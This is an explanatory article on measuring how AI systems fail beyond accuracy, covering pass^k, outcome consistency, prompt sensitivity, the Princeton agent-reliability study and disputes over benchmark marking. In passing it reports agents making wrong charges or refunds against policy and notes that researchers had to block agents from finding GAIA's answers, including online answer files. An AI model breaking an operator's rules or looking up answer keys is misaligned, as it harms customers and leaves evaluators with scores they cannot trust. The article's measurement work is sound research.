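# Measuring how AI systems fail, apart from how often they fail

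## What an error rate leaves out

Evaluators usually test an AI system by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks, marking each result right or wrong, and reporting a single figure, either the accuracy (the share of results that are right) or the error rate (the share that are wrong). A set of questions or tasks together with its marking scheme is called a benchmark. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers compare them. Lawmakers use benchmarks too. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society at large, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*.

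Systems with the same error rate can fail in very different ways. One may repeat a single mistake while another errs at random. They can also differ in how often their checkers fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) made this point about image recognition in *Beyond accuracy*, where two systems can reach similar accuracy by very different strategies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made it about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Researchers have since proposed many measures to capture what an error rate misses.

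### The table behind the score

The full record of an evaluation is a set of tables, one for each combination of system and prompt (the wording of the instructions). Each row is an item, meaning one question or task, and each column is a run, meaning one attempt at every item. Each cell holds the system's answer and the mark it received. A modest study of 100 items, five runs, four prompts and three systems fills 6,000 cells.

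Accuracy is the average of a system's marks over all its cells, so shuffling its wrong answers around the table wouldn't change it. The other measures based on marks depend on where the wrong answers are. Reading along a row, from run to run, shows whether a system repeats its successes and failures. Reading down a column shows whether failures are concentrated in certain kinds of item. Comparing a system's sheets shows whether a harmless rewording lowers its marks, and comparing them with another system's sheets shows whether both fail in the same places. The answers themselves, which the marks don't record, show whether a system makes the same mistake each time it gets an item wrong.

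Few evaluators fill in more than a small part of this table. Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found none that separated out the variation due to prompt wording or model settings. A typical published score comes from one run with one wording, which fills a single column.

### Two systems with the same score

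Suppose two systems take the same 100-item test five times. System A gets the same 80 items right and the same 20 wrong every time. System B has an 80% chance of getting each item right on each attempt, independent of its other attempts. Both have an error rate of 20%.

| Share of items on which | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| a single run is right, on average | 80% | 80% |
| all five runs are right | 80% | 32.8% |
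| at least three of the five are right | 80% | 94.2% |
| at least one of the five is right | 80% | 99.97% |

B's chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. Its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, so its chance of at least one success is 99.97%. Researchers write pass^5 for the chance that all five runs succeed and pass@5 for the chance that at least one does.

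A and B also mark the extremes for any system with 80% accuracy whose repeated attempts at an item are independent. Its pass^5 must lie between B's 32.8% and A's 80%, and its pass@5 between A's 80% and B's 99.97%. These limits hold because the fifth power is a convex function, so spreading the success rates of individual items apart around a fixed average can only raise the average of their fifth powers. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't distinguish a system that almost never succeeds on all five attempts at a hard item from one that succeeds on all five attempts at most items.

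Which system is better depends on the job. A programmer with automatic tests that reliably pick out a working solution should prefer B, since one success in five tries is enough. A company that handles the same kinds of refund request every day may prefer A, particularly if its staff can find out which 20 kinds A gets wrong and handle those themselves. They couldn't do this with B, because any item may fail on any day.

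An operator can also exploit B's variation by voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument that if each independent answer is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough sample is almost certain to be right. It also reports that voting over 40 samples raised a Google language model, PaLM-540B, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Many of the model's errors must have been like B's for voting to help that much, since voting would have changed nothing on A. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a system gets an item right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority of five is right just 31.7% of the time. If the wrong answers differ from one another, though, the correct one can win with far less than half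 the votes.

Real benchmarks contain milder versions of the same contrast. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one in its summary of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks: solving word problems about small tables of data, and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions, as A's did. The results on the logic task were closer to B's.

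### Chance, spread and agreement

Language models can be unpredictable in the way B is because of how they generate text. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text (tokens), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. A sampling program then draws one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the program pick less probable pieces more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, so using the same seed should reproduce the same draws. As Messing notes, setting the temperature to zero hides the model's uncertainty, since the program outputs the most probable piece even when several are nearly tied. This does not turn a B into a true A, and some variation between runs can remain because of how servers carry out the arithmetic.

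Variance is the usual measure of spread. For marks of 1 and 0 with an average of 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so A and B have the same variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) split the score on each question into its average and a random remainder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from different answers to the same question. The 0.16 comes entirely from the first part for A and entirely from the second for B.

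The division determines how much an evaluator gains by running a test again. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value being estimated. For one run over 100 questions, it is √(0.16/100), or four percentage points, for both systems. Averaging five runs cuts B's standard error to 1.8 points. Five runs of A are no better than one, because its score on these 100 questions never changes and its expected score on new questions of the same kind remains uncertain by four points. NIST therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. When Wang compared real models in pairs on the same questions, variation between answers to the same question typically added more noise to the difference in scores than variation between questions did, so averaging over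 runs often helps.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Errors of two systems are correlated when both fail on the same items more often than independent failures would. Agreement between accurate systems needs a correction before it means much, because they agree often by luck. Two independent systems with 80% accuracy are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they match on 68% without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Geirhos and colleagues adapted to compare machines with humans, subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

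κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose system C, like A, is always wrong on 20 items, and ten of those are among A's 20. A and C are both right on 70 items and both wrong on ten, so they agree on 80% of items and their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.375. Two copies of A would have a kappa of 1, and A and B would have a kappa of about 0.

Studies that try to predict which answers are wrong often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a score, such as a system's stated confidence, is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5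 for random guessing.

### Three uses of the word "consistency"

Researchers use the word "consistency" for quite different things. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found no commonly agreed definition. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other.

In work on agents, outcome consistency usually describes one system over repeated runs, and it is high when the runs on an item all succeed or all fail. System A's outcome consistency is perfect, including on the 20 items it always gets wrong. Error consistency, a term from Geirhos and colleagues, measures whether two systems get the same items wrong, after correcting for chance. A system can have perfect outcome consistency and still have no error consistency with another system.

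"Self-consistency" most often means a third thing, majority voting: sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the majority answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) gave the method that name. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more than incorrect ones do, which does not hold for a system that repeats the same wrong answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "self-consistency" for coherence between a model's answers to related prompts, for example whether its verdict on a question changes when the user reveals an opinion.

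### Four tests for a measure

Anyone can invent a new measure, and using one costs money, since most require many more cells of the table than accuracy does. Four tests help sort them.

The first is precision, meaning whether a second measurement of the same system would give nearly the same value. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, compares a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high with one that fluctuates. Only the steady one is reliable, though neither is accurate. How a system fails is often harder to measure precisely than its accuracy. For example, after five runs, about a third of B's items show five successes and look exactly like A's good items. Error bars can also understate the uncertainty. In two applications, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for the choice of prompt and judge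 model. Adding more items does not close the gap, because each new item passes through the same prompt and the same judge.

A measure should also be distinct from accuracy, because it adds little if it ranks systems in the same order. Some overlap is arithmetic. By the argument above, a system with 99% accuracy must have a pass^5 of at least 95.1%, which leaves little room for systems to differ. Other overlap can be found only by looking at data. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. One benchmark of social bias tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias.

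A measure is stable across settings if its result survives a change of prompt, item set or model version. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how a measure can be precise without being stable in this way. In its simulated data, three language models grade 120 short texts five times under each of four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs of a single configuration have a median reliability of .93, where 1 is perfect. Once the choice of wording and model counts as a source of error, the reliability of a single rating drops to .74. Running the same configuration five times raises that only to .78, whereas four ratings spread over two wordings and two models reach .88.

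The last test is whether the measure predicts an outcome outside the evaluation that produced it, such as failures after deployment or errors that a reviewer misses. Psychologists call this predictive criterion validity, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the term to agents, where the outcome is performance in real use. Evidence that measures pass this test is scarce. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, slightly under half of which had no reported justification or evidence that they measure what they claim to.

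A measure can pass the other three tests and fail this one. An example is the average length, in words, of a system's wrong answers. With enough items it could be measured precisely. It might have no relation to accuracy, and it might hold steady across prompts and benchmarks, as habits of style often do. But nobody should use it to decide whether to put a system in charge of refunds. Kishore's simulation contains a less obvious case, in which simulated graders reward long texts more than human graders do. Every model and wording shares this bias, so the reliability checks miss it. The conventional checks of agreement with humans miss it too, and Kishore finds it only by testing for length directly. Caban concludes more generally that agreement among raters about a distorted input shows only that they saw the same distortion.

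A prediction is also always about something specific. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that validity depends on the claim someone wants to support and how they will use it, so the same number can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly ask engineers to support any claim that a system is reliable with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Even a correct prediction may not change a decision. Outcome consistency separates A from B perfectly, but it is of no use to a firm whose staff will redo every answer by hand whichever system it buys.

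## Whether repeated runs give the same result

For any number of runs k, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If a system succeeds on an item with probability p and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Averaging over the items gives each measure for the whole test. The two diverge quickly as k grows. For example, an item with a 90% success rate has a pass@10 of practically 100% and a pass^10 of 35%.

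In 2024, Yao and colleagues used pass^k with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. It suits customer service because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund isn't helped by the agent's likely success on another attempt. Pan and colleagues include pass^k among the measurements they recommend for AI systems.

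An evaluator has to estimate p from a count of successes, and putting the observed rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Suppose four of five runs succeed. Squaring the observed rate of 0.8 gives a pass^2 of 0.64. But five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeed in only six of them, so the unbiased estimate is 0.60. In general, with c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the fraction of groups of k runs that contain only failures.

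Neither figure measures consistency alone. A pass^5 of about 40% could come from a system that always solves the same 40% of items, or from one that solves each item 83% of the time.

### A score for agreement between runs

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, proposed outcome consistency to fill this gap:

outcome consistency = the average over items of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of an item's runs that succeed. An item scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, an item can score only 1 (all the same), 0.36 (a four-to-one split) or 0.04 (a three-to-two split). For example, an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs scores only 0.04 on that item.

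The formula is the same as 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which is one minus the ratio of the runs' variance to 0.25, the largest variance that marks of 1 and 0 can have. Two new runs of an item agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus one. A true score of 0.80 therefore means that two runs of the same item agree 90% of the time.

The score is too high on average when there are few runs. An item with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but five runs all agree 6.25% of the time, split four to one 31.25% of the time, and split three to two otherwise. The expected score is therefore 0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.625 × 0.04, or 0.2. In general, using K independent runs raises the expected score above the true score by 1/K of the gap between the true score and 1. A score from five runs therefore can't be compared directly with one from 20. If all systems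 have five runs, this bias doesn't change their ranking, but it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth.

*AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Princeton HAL's dashboard for the study, explains that an early preprint miscalculated this measure, so readers should also check which version they are looking at. The preprint divided the variance of an item's runs by p̂(1 − p̂). For pass-or-fail marks, these two quantities differ only by a factor of K/(K − 1), so with five runs the ratio was always 1.25 unless the runs were unanimous. A ratio of 1.25 made the score negative, and the program set it to 0. In effect, the preprint reported the share of items with unanimous runs. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanied the preprint, comes from that formula. All the scores below use the corrected one.

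### Paths and costs

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, which matters to an auditor who has to check what an agent did. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation in two ways. Princeton HAL's *Methodology* restricts both measures to successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

One measure compares how often each type of action occurs. Let P and Q be the shares of each action type in two runs, and let M be the average of P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P from M and of Q from M. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. The score is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of runs. The other measure compares the order of the actions using the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions,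 deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The score is one minus the average, over all pairs of runs, of the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence.

Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and issues a refund. On a second run, it checks the policy before looking up the booking. The action frequencies are identical, so the score that compares frequencies is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of three actions, so the score that compares sequences is 0.33.

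The paper defines this score as 1 minus the divergence between runs, whereas the methodology page defines it as 1 minus the square root of the divergence. If one run splits its actions 50–50 between two tools and another splits them 75–25, the paper's formula gives 0.95 and the methodology page's gives 0.78. Anyone reproducing the scores would need to check which formula the code uses.

Resource consistency covers time, money, calls to outside services and similar costs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and then computes

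resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

If every resource has a standard deviation half its mean, the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes it impossible to budget for even if it is perfectly accurate.

### Why results differ at temperature zero

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, and Rabanser and colleagues list several reasons. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

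A language model computes each probability from very long sums of this kind. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The chip can add the numbers in a different order if the batch size changes or if it schedules the parallel parts of a calculation differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely to be the top choice, the model may continue with a different word, and everything it writes afterward depends on that word. For an agent, the new word may be part of a search query, which then returns different information.

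Some of the variation also comes from outside the model. An agent that browses the live web may find a changed page, and one that talks to a simulated customer may get a different reply. The score therefore describes the model together with its tools and surroundings.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, each with a single correct answer. In the τ-bench tasks, the model acts as an airline's agent, changing bookings, processing refunds and so on, and a run passes only if the database ends up in the right state. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Each model attempted each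 task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't have this setting and ran with their defaults.

The study's twelve measures fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome, action frequency, action order, resource use | five runs of every task |
| Robustness | tool faults, changed data formats, reworded prompts | accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
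| Predictability | calibration, discrimination, Brier score | the agent's own confidence rating, from 0 to 100, after each task |
| Safety | compliance, harm severity | a language model's search of each run for broken rules |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Safety stays outside it, because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page. After adjusting for the inflation in these scores from having only five runs, two attempts at the same question disagreed about 10% of the time for the most consistent models and about 26% of the time for the least. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run (0.71 to 0.90) but varied more in the order (0.53 to 0.79). Rabanser and colleagues interpret this gap as a weakness in planning. Its size may support them, but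 its direction partly follows from how the measures are defined, since two runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same action frequencies, but runs with the same frequencies can differ in order. Resource consistency ranged from 0.54 to 0.77.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Among the Google models listed on Princeton HAL's *Provider* page, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.73 for consistency on GAIA, while on τ-bench Flash scored 0.73 and Pro 0.66. However, 26 tasks are too few to establish that 0.07 difference. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

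Rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to a different search, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. Most frontier models lost little on τ-bench, perhaps because its tools allow only a few sensible courses of action. Researchers disagree about how much of this kind of sensitivity is real.

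Tool faults, by contrast, had little effect on GAIA, where 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers made tools fail. But the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls fail, and the testing program then tries up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so a fault should reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

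The results for confidence are mixed. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, had better calibration, which is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination, the AUROC of the agent's confidence, did not improve on GAIA and in some cases got worse. Among Google's models, it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but from a low base. For most models there, handing the least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than handing over random ones. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* entry gives an AUROC of 0.57.

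Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, 86% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs had no violations, compared with 97% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, which is hard to reconcile with some of its scores. GPT-5.2's harm score of 0.375 means that, among runs with violations, the worst violation in each had an average weight of 0.625, on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1. That average is rough because few runs had violations, and it depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

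Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and close to none on GAIA. In the final version, they added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. They also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none of them released after May, so the conclusion may not hold for later models.

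### How far the scores depend on accuracy

Outcome consistency is not fully independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. A system with a success rate of 0.95 on every item has a true score of 0.81, while one with a success rate of 0.6 on every item has a true score of 0.04. As with B, neither system's success rate varies between items, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from accuracy.

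For a system with accuracy a, the true consistency score must lie between (2a − 1)² and 1. At 50% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, at 80% it must be at least 0.36, and at 99% at least 0.96. The same minimums apply at 20% and 1% accuracy, so a system that nearly always fails also gets a high score. For example, the researchers audited their own software and found that a missing component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. A fault like that lowers accuracy while giving each affected task a perfect consistency score.

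The preprint's formula was meant to remove the effect of accuracy by dividing by the variance expected at each item's success rate. The corrected formula divides by a constant and so does not attempt this. The adjustment is possible at the level of the whole test, by asking how far the score lies above its floor:

adjusted consistency = (C − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

where C is outcome consistency after correction for the number of runs. This equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items, as in Wang's division of evaluation noise. System A gets 1 and system B gets 0, whatever their accuracy. The study doesn't report the figure, but it follows from the published GAIA scores if the five runs are independent.

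| Model on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Least accurate of the 15 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The least accurate model ties for the highest published consistency score, mostly because it fails so often. After adjustment for accuracy, its score falls well below those of Google's models. The finding that small models are consistent therefore has to be checked for each model, since a weak model can score high by failing consistently. The finding holds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still matches Gemini 2.5 Pro after the adjustment. GPT-5.5's accuracy does not explain its inconsistency.

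Calibration has a similar problem. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its calibration score equals its accuracy, and so does its Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 79.2% on GAIA, a calibration score of 0.79, a Brier score of 0.80 and an AUROC not far above chance, which is about what constant certainty would produce. A model like this can improve its calibration score just by getting more answers right. Accuracy doesn't fully explain every model's calibration score, since the model at the top of the GAIA leaderboard had a calibration score of 0.97 with an accuracy of 68.5%. But the Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so accuracy affects that score too.

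Consistency still provides information beyond accuracy. Across the 15 models tested on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency was only about 0.3. Four models with accuracies between 30% and 35% had outcome consistency scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.73.

Rabanser and colleagues address the broader objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never errs is consistent by definition, but say current agents are far from that point. Until then, agents with the same accuracy can still differ as A and B do, and developers can find and then fix or contain only failures like A's. They also argue that perfect scores will remain out of reach because benchmarks keep getting harder. This argument is weaker, because a firm's refund requests don't get harder when a new benchmark appears, and accuracy on a fixed job could rise until consistency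 hardly matters. In their essay, the researchers put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

### Outcome consistency against the four tests

Outcome consistency can be measured fairly precisely if a test has enough items. Suppose 70% of the items score 1, 20% score 0.36 and 10% score 0.04. The standard error is then about 0.03 for GAIA's 165 questions and 0.07 for the 26 airline tasks. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA is far larger than the standard error, but many of the differences on τ-bench are not.

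The measure is partly distinct from accuracy, and more so after the adjustment above.

The stability of a consistency score across settings is doubtful. Princeton HAL's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 shows an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another could give a different profile. They also note that testing at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. A consistency score should therefore come from tasks and software close to those the agent will work with.

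It is not known whether the score predicts anything outside the test. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed three public failures and argued that their measures could have given warning of each. One was a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They suggest that a low outcome consistency score would have revealed that it gave different answers to the same question. But they didn't run the measures on any of these systems, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same illegal advice would have had a perfect consistency score. They also propose requiring minimum consistency scores before release, but a minimum is hard to set without knowing how failures in use change with the score. Finding that out would require records of both failures and the number of tasks attempted. Pan and colleagues point out that operators rarely record the number of tasks, so their incident counts can't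 be turned into rates.

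## Whether results survive a new prompt or a new seed

A system that always gives the same answer to the same request may still change its answer when a detail that should not matter changes. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which correctly picked William McKinley as the man on the 500-dollar bill with one prompt but picked Benjamin Franklin with another.

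Anyone who can send requests to a model can vary the prompt's wording, format, language or few-shot examples (solved examples that show what the user wants). Varying the training seed is harder because it means training the model again. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. A firm can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further for the firm's own task) with several seeds, but only the developer can repeat the original training. Even for fine-tuning, comparisons across seeds are rare because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

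### Measuring sensitivity to wording

The Princeton study measures prompt robustness as a ratio of two accuracies, which misses changes that cancel out. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio is still 1.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures that use the individual answers. They apply to classification, where a model assigns each text to one of C classes. A language model first writes many versions of the instruction (30 in their experiments). For each text, the evaluator averages the predicted class probabilities over all the versions, which gives a value p(y) for each class y. Sensitivity is the entropy of these averages divided by its maximum:

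sensitivity = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

The score is 0 if every version of the prompt leads to the same class and 1 if the versions spread evenly over all the classes. Computing it doesn't require the correct answers, so a firm can use it on unlabeled requests from its own customers.

The other measure adds yet another meaning to the word "consistency", and it does require the correct class of each text. It compares the averages p and q for two texts that belong to the same class:

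consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Suppose a model sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they ask for. It labels one question "number" under 18 of the 30 versions and "entity" under the other 12, so the sensitivity is 0.38. It labels a second question "number" under 27 versions and "entity" under three. The consistency of the pair is 0.7. Errica and colleagues suggest that when sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rewordings cause similar mistakes across the class and a better prompt may fix them. When consistency is low, the classifier itself may be the problem. Neither quantity measures accuracy, since a classifier that puts every text in the same class has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1.

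Measuring sensitivity can help an engineer find a fault. Errica and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on 500 questions and found that the ten it was most sensitive to all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. They added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to label questions about dates as "number", and the share of correct labels on those ten questions rose from 51% to 86%.

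Few-shot examples can make a model steadier without making it more accurate. On one task with three classes, adding an example of each class cut the sensitivity of Mixtral, another open-weight model, from 0.20 to 0.02, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 65%. For Llama 3 on a different task, the same change cut sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.05 and raised accuracy from 57% to 82%. Errica and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which reordering the examples could lower a model's accuracy almost to chance on sentiment classification.

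### How far rewording moves scores

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in existing benchmarks and tested eight models on them. For four of the models, the table shows the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Drop in accuracy (points) | Typos and spacing | Stray quotation marks, spaces and line breaks | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
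|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases barely lowered the scores of any model except GPT-5, while typos lowered the scores of all of them. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering reduced its average loss from typos and similar damage only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although that figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

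Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's marks into variance between questions and variance across variants of the same question. They call the second part's share of the total brittleness. It equals one minus the adjusted consistency described earlier, with reworded prompts in place of repeated runs. Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

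Those shares sound worse than they are, because a few unstable questions can account for most of the variance. Suppose a model is always right on 80 of 100 questions and right on half the variants of the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, so the total variance is 0.09. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, so the brittleness is 56% even though the results on four-fifths of the questions never change. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so their figures, which they describe as upper bounds, include ordinary variation between runs.

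In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan and colleagues at NVIDIA tested nine open-weight models with ten prompts per benchmark. They recorded accuracy and a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but there were exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had consistency rates of 72.0% and 70.8%, yet the newer model's accuracy was 6.6 points higher. Reordering the answer options also changed the gaps between models. Depending on the order, Llama 3.1 405B could appear one point better than the 70B version (70.5% against 69.5%) or twelve points better (75% against 63%).

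The ten prompts differed in more than wording, since some told the models to reason step by step and others didn't. One prompt that demanded a single-letter reply lowered every model's accuracy so much that the researchers left it out of their analysis. Accuracy may have dropped because the prompt discouraged the models from reasoning first.

### The dispute over rigid marking

Many evaluations mark answers with a program that searches the text for a pattern such as "Answer: B", or compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as its next token. If the model gives the right answer in an unexpected form, the program marks it wrong. A new prompt can therefore lower the score by changing only the form of the answers.

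In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that mechanical marking explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and had a language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under mechanical marking ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the language model judged the answers. The average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models rose from 0.30 with mechanical marking to 0.92 with the judge.

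The effect was weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the rank correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The headline figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and adding models of clearly different strength makes any ranking look more stable.

Their own human check also complicates the conclusion. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The other 27% changed between right and wrong with the template, and on GPQA 48% did. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability. But rigid marking can't have caused the remaining changes, because people read the answers. Average scores held steady largely because gains on some questions offset losses on others. (On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the templates also contained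 different few-shot examples, so wording alone may not explain the changes there.)

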